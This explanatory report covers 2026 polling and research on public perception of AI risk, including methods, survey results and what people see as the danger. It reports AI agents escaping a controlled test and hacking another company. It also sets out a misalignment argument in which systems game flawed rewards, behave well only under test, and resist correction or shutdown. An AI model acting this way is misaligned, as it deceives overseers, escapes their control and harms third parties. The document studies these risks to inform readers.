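# Public understanding of AI risk: what people believe, what videos and games change, and the use of AI-generated media

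## What counts as understanding AI risk, and how is it measured?

Public understanding of AI risk means what people without specialist training know and believe about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It is studied by pollsters, academic researchers, and campaign groups that want the public to be more worried. Some studies measure how worried people are and others measure what they know about the risks, and neither result can be inferred from the other.

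### The dangers that surveys ask about

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task, such as chatbots) into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society at large. The report is a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

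Malicious use, or misuse, is the easiest kind of AI risk to grasp. The system does what its user wants, and the user intends harm. For example, people use AI to run scams, write malicious code, make sexual images of someone without consent, or look for help with a biological weapon.

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. This can happen even if nobody wishes harm and the system is neither conscious nor hostile. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can come about. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but the answers did not improve. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the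 same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Loss of control is a possible later outcome in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues think this would require capable systems, a tendency in those systems to use their capabilities against human oversight, and a setting that gives them the access to do it. Misalignment and loss of control are not interchangeable terms, because the tendency could come from misalignment or from a person who instructs a system to escape control.

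Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a wording they took from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Under this wording, someone who thinks extinction is impossible could still give a high number because they expect humanity to survive but machines to end up in charge.

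Other harms need no future breakthrough. Job loss is the most familiar, and economists disagree about how large it will be. In research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Bias means that a system treats some groups worse than others, for instance because it has learned from records of past discrimination. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, reports that public surveys also find considerable worry about privacy. Someone asked about "harm from AI" may have any of these in mind, and the answer alone does not show which.

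### Concern, salience, comprehension and policy support

The most common measure is prompted concern, the worry people report when a survey names a danger and asks about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with answers from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all". Almost three quarters chose one of the two answers that expressed worry. But respondents give up nothing by saying they are worried, and they may not have thought about the subject before the survey.

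Salience is how readily people think of an issue, or how highly they rank it against others, without being prompted. Gallup (2026) measures it by asking the open question "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In February 2026, the most common answers were government and poor leadership, at 29%, and immigration, at 20%, according to Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem*. Someone who tells Quinnipiac they are very concerned about AI may still not think of it when answering Gallup's question.

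Many voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction but don't consider AI a top issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll in which 27% of registered voters called human extinction from AI likely, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and only about 2% did both. The title overstates this result, because a voter who ranks the cost of living and health care higher may still care about extinction.

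Comprehension is the ability to say correctly how a danger is supposed to arise. None of the questions so far tests it. An invented multiple-choice question that would test it could ask, "Why might an AI system, with nobody tampering with it, act against the wishes of the company that built it?" The choices could be that it has come to resent people, that its chips have worn out, or that its training rewarded something slightly different from what the company wanted, which is the correct answer. Comprehension is separate from worry, since someone who wrongly picks resentment may be frightened, and an engineer who answers correctly may think the danger negligible.

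Researchers have tested whether people know what AI is, though this falls short of testing whether they know how it could go wrong. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites a British study in which about half of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI and a quarter associated it mainly with robots. These results suggest that people who say they are "concerned" about AI may have quite different things in mind.

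Supporting a policy is also different from believing in a particular risk. Quinnipiac asked whether companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. A respondent could say yes because they worry about fraud or lost jobs, or distrust the companies, without thinking about extinction. Someone who takes extinction seriously could still say no, perhaps because they fear a rival country would pull ahead.

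Some questions fall between these categories. Kestin and Soares asked people whether they agreed that the world should make it a priority to keep AI from wiping out humanity, as it should with threats like pandemics and nuclear war. Although the question mentions priority, it is closer to a measure of prompted concern than of salience, because it names the danger and people can agree without ranking anything else lower.

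Concern about AI has several parts that can vary independently. Brauner and colleagues had 1,100 people in Germany each rate 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade. Participants separately judged how likely, how risky and how useful each development was, and how good or bad it was overall. Across the statements, perceived risk and benefit together accounted for about 96% of the variation in the overall rating, while expected likelihood had no significant relation to it. Asking how likely people think a development is, then, is a poor way to measure how much it worries them, and studies of AI risk use both kinds of question.

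### What a poll and its margin of error cover

A representative poll uses the answers of one or two thousand people to estimate how a whole population would answer. For this to work, chance must decide who takes part, not their interest in the subject. For its April 2026 poll, Fox News (2026) had pollsters draw 1,001 registered voters at random from a national voter file and interview them by telephone or online. Some groups answer less often than others, so pollsters usually weight the results, counting answers from under-represented groups more heavily.

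The margin of error accounts for chance in who is sampled. For a simple random sample it is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people giving an answer and n is the number of people interviewed. With 2,000 interviews and an even split, it is 2.2 percentage points. If pollsters repeated the poll many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within that distance of the true figure.

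The margin of error is larger for smaller groups. For a subgroup of 200 people it is about 7 points, so a striking figure for young men in a national poll, for example, may be mostly noise. The margin is also larger for a comparison than for a single figure. Between two polls of 1,000 people each, a change of less than about 4 points could be due to chance.

Weighting adds further uncertainty, which Gallup allows for in its margins of error. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a weighted survey of 2,000 American adults. The survey's reported margin of ±2.2 points is exactly what the formula gives without an allowance for weighting, so the real margin is probably somewhat wider.

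A poll's margin of error does not account for the effects of question wording, and interviewing more people does not remove them. Gallup and Fox News both warn that wording can shift results, and Fox News says the order of the questions can too. Kestin and Soares, for example, changed the wording of the question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers by adding an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention. They acknowledge that this may have pushed their respondents' estimates above those of the researchers.

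### Before-and-after studies and experiments

A single poll cannot show whether an article or a video changed anyone's mind. The simplest way to find out is a pre-post study, which asks the same people the same questions before and after a message. Kestin and Soares did this at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. About 180 people came, 129 answered the survey before the talk and 113 answered it afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people. Soares had an obvious interest in the outcome, because he gave the talk, it was about his own book, and he is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI.

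The weakness of the design is that other things can also change people's answers between the two surveys. By the second survey, people have already seen the question and had time to think about it. If the gap is longer, they may also have read the news.

A randomised experiment deals with this by randomly assigning people to different messages. This makes the groups alike on average, in their existing beliefs as well as their age and education. As EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains, researchers can then attribute a difference between the groups to the effect of the message, plus some random noise.

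In an invented example, researchers ask people for the chance that AI will cause human extinction, show half of them a video about AI risk and the other half a video about gardening, and then ask again. The average estimate rises from 20% to 30% in the AI group and from 20% to 26% in the gardening group. The gardening video presumably taught nobody about AI, so those 6 points must come from something else, such as being asked twice. The AI video accounts for the remaining 4 points. Researchers running a pre-post study of the AI group alone would have attributed all 10 points to the video.

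Whether a study can distinguish a 4-point difference from chance depends on the size of the groups. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they scatter around the average) of 25 points, which is also an invented figure. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points, slightly less than the 4-point difference. With 100 in each group, the margin is about 7 points, so the study couldn't distinguish the difference from chance.

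### Where such studies go wrong

Participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and respond accordingly, which is called a demand effect. The psychologist Martin Orne raised this concern in 1962 about laboratory volunteers who try to be "good subjects". Random assignment does not remove the effect, because people who have just watched a video about AI catastrophe can guess the study's purpose far more easily than people who watched one about gardening.

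Experiments can test how much participants change their answers to match what they think researchers expect. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) reran five published designs with more than 12,000 people, and told a randomly chosen part of the participants the purpose of the study. In one design, participants read a news story about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some saw a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. Telling participants the purpose did not change the results. Paying them to give the expected answer sometimes did, but not on average across all the experiments. In their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) likewise conclude that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

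In the blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a researcher named Sood suggests that noise in online surveys may instead explain the result, because people who barely read the questions will not pick up hints either. If so, they will also barely take in the message under test, and the experiment will understate its effect on an attentive viewer.

These reassuring findings also come largely from online surveys, where participants and researchers never meet. Mummolo and Peterson note that demand effects in laboratory work come mainly from subtle cues researchers give in person. A lecture hall is closer to a laboratory than to an online survey in this respect. Kestin and Soares concede that people who had just heard a talk on extinction may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates, and that anonymity only partly helps. A World Bank blog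 post lists the usual remedies, including waiting between the programme and the survey, having someone else run the survey, and recording what people do as well as what they say.

Self-selected audiences are a different problem. People who attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not a cross-section of the public, and the Harvard audience's median estimate was already around 50% before the talk. Results from such an audience may not generalize well to people who would never have attended.

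Some researchers skip the first survey and ask afterwards, "Are you more concerned now?" This takes less work, but the answers are hard to trust because respondents have to remember what they used to think and the question is leading. Kestin and Soares avoided this for their main measure, but they asked people only after the event how much they had known about the subject before it. An hour with a specialist could well lead people to lower their estimate.

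The Harvard surveys took place on one evening, with no follow-up to check whether any change lasted. They also did not test comprehension. Attendees gave a probability, a confidence rating and a view on priorities, all of which could change without anyone learning how misalignment is supposed to work.

### The deficit model

Many efforts to inform the public are based on what science communication researchers call the deficit model, the idea that people hold the wrong attitude to a technology because they lack facts, and that supplying the facts will change their attitude. AI enthusiasts may assume that the public worries because it knows too little about AI, while campaigners may assume that the public is calm for the same reason.

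The evidence fits neither version well. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. A comparison of 375 laypeople and 46 experts on nanotechnology found that their disagreement reflected different values as well as gaps in knowledge, and research on nuclear waste found that moral values and attitudes shaped perceived risk more than cognitive factors did. The paper's own survey of 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts found that the experts saw less risk and more benefit in AI, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit when they judged a development overall. Facts might narrow a disagreement about how large a risk is, but it is much less clear that they would change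 how much a person thinks risk should count.

However, Brauner and colleagues call for better public education, and other studies they review link familiarity with AI to greater trust in it. Most of this research is correlational. It compares people who already know more with people who know less, and the two groups differ in many other ways. To find out how learning affects worry, a study has to teach some people and not others, then measure both groups' knowledge and worry.

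## How worried are people about advanced AI?

Most Americans tell pollsters that advanced AI worries them and that companies should develop it more slowly. Far fewer expect it to end in catastrophe. Depending on the question, between 17% and 73% of people in 2026 polls could be counted as worried about human extinction or something close to it. Worry about AI in general rose between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, and answers to the few questions that pollsters repeated in September had changed little since then.

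### Worry about human survival

In a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September 2026, 38% of American adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 35% were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. The poll sampled 1,202 people, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's report *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 2.8 points before adjusting for weighting.

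The news outlet Politico asked about the size of the risk rather than people's concern, because people can be concerned about an outcome they think unlikely. Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These groups add up to 63%, which the news coverage described as "about two-thirds".

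The 63% is best read as the share who think the risk is large enough to take seriously, because people may mean different things by "moderate". One person may use the word for a 5% chance, because 5% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake, and another may use it for 40%. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. Someone who settled on 15% would think humanity much more likely to survive than not, yet could reasonably answer either "moderate" or "significant". Only the 17% who answered "almost certain" seem to expect AI to destroy humanity, and even some of them may have meant only that it almost certainly *could*.

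Other wordings give lower totals. In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that a technology would cause the end of the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. That is 32 points below Quinnipiac's figure, even though "a technology" could include nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI. Some of the gap may be a real change in opinion during the six months between the polls. But YouGov's wording did not prompt people to think of AI, and it referred to a technology that *will* end the human race. It is easier to worry that something *could* threaten survival. The share was lower still when The Argument asked whether extinction was likely.

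| What people said | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | September 2026 | 63% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | March 2026 | 41% |
| Very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 38% |
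| At least a significant risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | September 2026 | 37% |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely (registered voters) | May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity | September 2026 | 17% |

In the two September polls, 38% and 37% of respondents chose the stronger of the worried answers, so a little over a third of American adults seem to have taken the danger very seriously that month. The larger totals also include people who chose the milder one.

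### Weighing harm against benefit

Pollsters also ask whether AI does more harm than good. More people choose harm than good in all of the polls below, but the share who choose harm depends on how easily respondents can avoid choosing. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 34% said more good than harm, and 13% gave no opinion. Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. The Straits Times reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, 11% thought the impact was positive, and the other half were not sure or did not answer.

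The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) included a middle option in its survey of 1,330 adults in February and March. In that survey, 42% gave a negative answer, 17% gave a positive one, and 32% chose the middle option, that the two were equal. The three surveys asked slightly different questions, as Quinnipiac asked about people's own future and Reuters/Ipsos about society now. Still, Quinnipiac's 53% probably includes many people who would have called themselves undecided if the question had made that easy.

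Agree-or-disagree questions have a different problem, because many people will agree with both a statement and its opposite. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans said that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% said it would have valuable ones. At least 21% must have agreed with both. They may expect some of each, which is sensible, but they would have looked like pessimists if the poll had offered only the first statement.

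Many Americans seem wary of AI rather than frightened of it. In an Ipsos poll from early 2026, 63% of American adults agreed that products and services using AI made them nervous, according to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*. A few weeks later, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and let them select all that applied. 54% chose "cautious", 47% chose the stronger "concerned", and 38% chose "skeptical".

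### Slowing down or stopping

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a poll on 24–28 September by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said so, while 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers, according to the pollsters' own article, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

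There is less agreement about what companies should do. Politico's pollsters asked people to choose between pausing development to reduce the risks, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing it, because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Pausing got 48% support and continuing got 31%, while 22% did not know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Only 16% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and 13% of those who voted for Kamala Harris did not know, so people who voted for neither must have been much less sure.

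A respondent who wanted companies to slow down without stopping had no obvious answer to that question. Quinnipiac offered four options, and slowing down was the most popular, at 47%. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, very few wanted to stop AI completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). This is consistent with Quinnipiac's 30%, because stopping until a safety check is a much smaller demand than stopping altogether.

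Support for slowing AI development is consistent across these wordings. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing it would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, with about a third undecided. Support for a halt depends much more on how the question is worded. Polls have found 48% of the public in favour of a pause but "very few" in favour of stopping, so a campaigner and an AI company could each accurately cite polling that supports their position.

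Attitudes to competition with China also depend on how the question is asked. When Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the world. Yet according to CBS News, most Americans also thought the country had to develop AI faster than China. These views are compatible if people want both countries to slow down with America still ahead. When AP-NORC asked about each priority separately, slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China extremely or very important, compared with the eight in ten who said this of human control.

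Opposition to hypothetical AI systems more powerful than today's is also strong. At the end of September, the communications firm Bryson Gillette, which had run the Future of Life Institute's survey the year before, polled 1,000 registered voters about "superintelligent AI", defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Many respondents had probably never considered such a system before, and the definition's mention of strategy and persuasion may have suggested that it would be hard to control.

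### Did the news of September 2026 change opinion?

Most of these polls took place during an unusual few weeks. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared AI could wipe out humanity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. President Trump rejected the idea, while Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown.

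People who have just heard the head of an AI company warn about AI may well give a more worried answer than they would have given in June or will give next March. To tell a lasting shift from a passing one, pollsters need to ask the same question before the news, during it and some months afterwards, so polls from September alone are not enough. The surveys published in October do not help much, because the AP-NORC and Bryson Gillette polls date from late September and Chapman University collected the data for its survey of Americans' fears in the spring.

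Timing also matters for interpreting the British results, because YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September, after a week of warnings from the industry.

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI is rare because most surveys cover a single moment, but a few questions have been asked repeatedly. The most useful is Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm than good, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By late September, after the hacking incident and the warnings, the figure was 53%. If all three polls were about the same size as the September one, chance could explain the small fall after March but not the rise before it.

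The Reuters/Ipsos series, which began in March, moved slightly in the other direction. The share who saw AI as having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, its highest level so far. With samples of this size, a 3-point rise could also be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the news changed people's views.

A clear majority of adults already thought AI was advancing too quickly well before the summer, but differences between pollsters are too large to show whether that share has since changed. In a survey on 17–23 February, 63% held this view, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The figure was 71% of all respondents in a YouGov poll in May and 64% in an AP-NORC poll in September. The Pew and AP-NORC figures are close, but 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, compared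 with almost nobody in the AP-NORC poll. Among Pew respondents who gave a view, 75% said AI was advancing too quickly.

The trend in worry about jobs is clearer. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who thought AI would decrease the number of job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, while the share who expected an increase fell from 13% to 7%. Gallup (2026) found a smaller rise, from 73% to 79%, in the share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. Among adults under 30, that share rose from 62% to 75%.

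The longest-running of the repeated questions, from Research!America (2026), was first asked in 2020. It had people choose between two statements, one that AI has tremendous potential to improve life and the other that it presents significant risks such as job loss, loss of privacy or data abuse. The share choosing the risks grew in every age group between 2020 and 2026. Neither statement mentions extinction or loss of control, so the trend reflects general worry about AI and cannot show whether fear of catastrophe also rose.

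Some apparent trends come from changes in survey questions. AI entered the top ten in Chapman's annual survey of fears this year, with "AI harming the political process" third at 51.9% and harm to the economy also on the list at 49.7%. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* (2026) points out that this was the first year the researchers included questions about AI, so it could not have made the list before. The order of the third to tenth fears is also very uncertain, because the margin of error is 3.79 points.

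In a 2023 survey, most American adults said they worried little about AI in their daily lives. Opinion has probably moved since then, but that result is hard to compare with the 2026 polls because the questions differ. Someone could worry very little from day to day and still tell Quinnipiac that they are somewhat concerned about human survival.

### Differences by party, age and use of AI

Democrats tend to be more worried than Republicans. In the Politico poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The Blaze reports that 17% of each group chose "almost certain". Most of the difference came from the "significant" answer, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. An Economist/YouGov poll on 18–21 September found a wider gap. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*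 (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

The parties may have moved apart over the summer. In an Economist/YouGov poll from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). By late September, the AP-NORC figures were 76% and 54%. Trump's opposition to a slowdown could explain why Republicans became less worried. However, the two polls came from different organisations, and in a CBS News poll from the same month, views did not closely follow age or party. Optimists and pessimists in the CBS poll differed in whether they expected AI to take jobs.

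Neither party had much of an advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats to do a better job on it, 21% trusted the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*).

The evidence on age is mixed, though most of it suggests that the youngest adults are the most negative about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of people under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. If each group had about 200 people, that gap would barely exceed the margin of error. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a much clearer difference in February and March. Among adults under 30, 53% gave a negative answer about AI and 9% a positive one, compared with 32% and 21% among those aged 65 and over.

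The Economist/YouGov poll from the early summer points the other way, with 28% of adults under 45 saying AI was moving at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older adults. The age bands may partly explain this. A 40-year-old counts as young in that poll but not in the other two, and in the Annenberg survey, people in their thirties and forties gave fewer negative answers than people in their twenties.

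In a Fox News poll of voters from December 2025, women were more likely than men to support a slower pace for AI, and mothers more likely than fathers. There is less evidence on education, and it comes mainly from the study that Brauner and colleagues cite, in which better-educated people tended to see AI as riskier.

People who use AI a lot worry about it less. In the Annenberg survey, 34% of heavy users gave a negative answer, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of people who did not use AI. Chapman's researchers found a similar pattern. In Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), the journalist David Brancaccio says he could not tell from the data whether familiarity had made these people more trusting or whether enthusiasts were more likely to use AI.

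Heavy users' lower level of worry about AI may not come from a better understanding of the dangers. In July 2026, researchers surveyed 5,154 American adults for a project that tracks opinion on AI. One of the researchers said in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) that use seemed to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. The participants were not a random sample, although the researchers weighted the results to match the population. The survey also cannot show that using AI caused the confidence.

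### Trust in AI companies

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust in them at all, 29% did not have much, and 3% had a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society.

This distrust does not always extend to what the companies' leaders say about danger. About half of the people in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. People can believe the warnings and still distrust the companies, since they may well lose trust in an executive who says his product could kill everyone and keeps building it.

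People also distrust AI-generated information, but many still use AI. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reported that 51% of Americans used AI for research, but only 21% trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Someone who says they "don't trust AI" could mean that they doubt a chatbot's accuracy or that they fear losing control of AI, which are separate concerns.

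### Are AI researchers more worried than the public?

The September polls covered only the public, so they can't show how the public compares with AI researchers. A fair comparison would ask both groups the same question at about the same time. Brauner and colleagues found that academic experts were less worried than the public, but those experts rated a range of possible developments, and someone can be relaxed about most uses of AI and still take extinction seriously.

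People who have worked in the technology industry are about as worried as everyone else. In YouGov's March survey, 43% of them were concerned about a technology ending the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. They were also more likely to say they were not concerned (51% compared with 45%), because fewer of them were unsure. Most people who have worked in technology have never done research on AI, so these figures are only a rough guide to what specialists think.

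The public warnings of September came from inside AI companies, which may have given people the impression that experts as a group are alarmed. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% shows that some specialists are, but a few prominent scientists are not a representative sample of AI researchers. Expert and public views are also hard to compare, because researchers who discuss extinction often give a percentage, while most polls of the public offer words such as "somewhat concerned" or "moderate", and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other.

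## What do people think the danger is?

When pollsters ask people to choose, more fear what humans will do with AI than what AI will do by itself. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked American adults this in September 2026, after weeks of news about AI agents that had escaped a test. It found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 2% volunteered that they expected no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

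The question measures which danger worries people more, not how worried they are about either. Someone terrified of autonomous agents but slightly more afraid of terrorists counts towards the 52%. However, the result helps to interpret the 73% in the same poll who were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Because 73% and 52% add up to 125%, at least a quarter of adults must be concerned about survival and also think misuse is the bigger worry. Some of them may be imagining a terrorist who uses AI to design a biological weapon, which is an existential risk that involves no misalignment.

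The two options also overlap. Suppose a company rushes a faulty system to market, and the system does enormous damage that nobody intended. One respondent might blame the people who released it, while another might blame the system itself. Researchers who worry about misalignment often have a case like this in mind.

### The misalignment argument in steps

The argument that misalignment could end in catastrophe goes roughly like this:

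1. Companies are building AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, and they want each new system to be more capable than the last.
2. Developers do not write a system's goals into it line by line. They train it by rewarding behaviour that looks right, so it may learn to pursue something slightly different from what they wanted.
3. Tests may miss the difference. A system can behave well in situations that resemble its training and badly in others, and a very capable one might recognise a test and behave well until it is over.
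4. Most goals are easier to achieve with more money, computing power and access, and very hard to achieve after being switched off. A system could therefore resist correction even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.
5. If such a system is capable enough, people may fail to stop it.
6. Competition gives companies a reason to release systems before they can rule this out, and a large enough loss of control might be permanent.

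A sceptic can reject any of these steps, for instance by arguing that training will improve or that people will always be able to switch a system off. Specialists also disagree about what the public gets wrong. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one expert thought the biggest risk was that people dismiss catastrophe as impossible. Another thought that people mistakenly blame rogue AI for catastrophic risk, and that the risk comes from slow damage to society, such as rising inequality.

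### What people name without prompting

The best recent evidence on what Americans think the danger is comes from open-ended answers in Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), which reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. Pew asked the 57% who rated the risks of AI to society as high or very high for their main reason.

The most common reason, given by 27% of the group, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships, for example by making people lazy or less able to think for themselves. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 18% mentioned damage to the accuracy of information, 17% doubted that people could control AI, and 11% mentioned crime or other malicious uses.

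Misuse looks like a much smaller worry here than in the Quinnipiac poll, partly because respondents had to think of it themselves and could give only one main reason. The categories also overlap, since someone who fakes a video to mislead voters is both misusing AI and damaging accurate information. But the most common answer fits neither of Quinnipiac's options, because nobody is attacking anyone when, for example, a student lets a chatbot do the thinking.

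Even the answers about control may have little to do with misalignment. The one that Pew Research Center quotes came from a man in his sixties who thought society would be too slow to regulate AI, and he did not mention AI systems resisting anyone. The 17% of the worried group who gave a lack of control as their main reason make up about 10% of all adults, and probably fewer meant something like misalignment.

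Brauner and colleagues describe a 2024 interview study with broadly similar findings, in which researchers spoke to 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. Both groups said that AI systems reflect the values and biases of the people who make them, and both worried about secrecy and the profit motive. The belief that AI reflects its makers' values is in one respect the reverse of misalignment, in which a system departs from what its makers wanted. Someone who believes that AI simply does what its makers value will probably look for the danger in bad companies, and may not see how a well-meaning company could also cause a disaster.

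No interview or open-answer study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked the public to explain how AI could cause a catastrophe. The closest surveys ask people to react to statements written by researchers.

### Robots, consciousness and control

In a British survey by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal (2019), about half of people gave a plausible definition of AI, and a quarter associated it mainly with robots. The researchers also studied eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. According to Brauner and colleagues' summary, people thought the benefits outweighed the concerns in only two, including the idea that AI would make life easier. Participants felt powerless over AI's development, which they thought governments and companies controlled. The survey predates ChatGPT, so fewer people may think of robots now that many have used a chatbot.

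Many academics blame films and sensational news for the public's ideas about AI. Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The scholars complained that stories of machines taking over distract people from what the technology can actually do. This is plausible, but the interviews show only what scholars think about the public. To show that films mislead people, researchers would have to ask the people who watch them.

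Some direct evidence suggests that people link danger to consciousness, though an AI system can be misaligned without being conscious. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked members of the public whether AI systems with subjective experience, meaning that there is something it feels like to be them, would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it. The average of 355 answers was 0.76 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). People were close to neutral, at 0.16, on whether such systems would be able to behave more morally. The first result shows that many people think consciousness would add to the danger, but not that they think AI must be conscious to be dangerous.

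In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, 64.4% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not.

The German research by Brauner and colleagues lets us compare these fears more closely. Their two papers use the same public sample, so they count as one piece of evidence about the public. The table shows how likely participants thought each development was and how risky it would be for them personally. The scores are averages on a scale from −100 to +100, so a score of 18 does not mean that 18% of people agreed.

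| Within ten years | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 68 | 91 | 68 | 78 |
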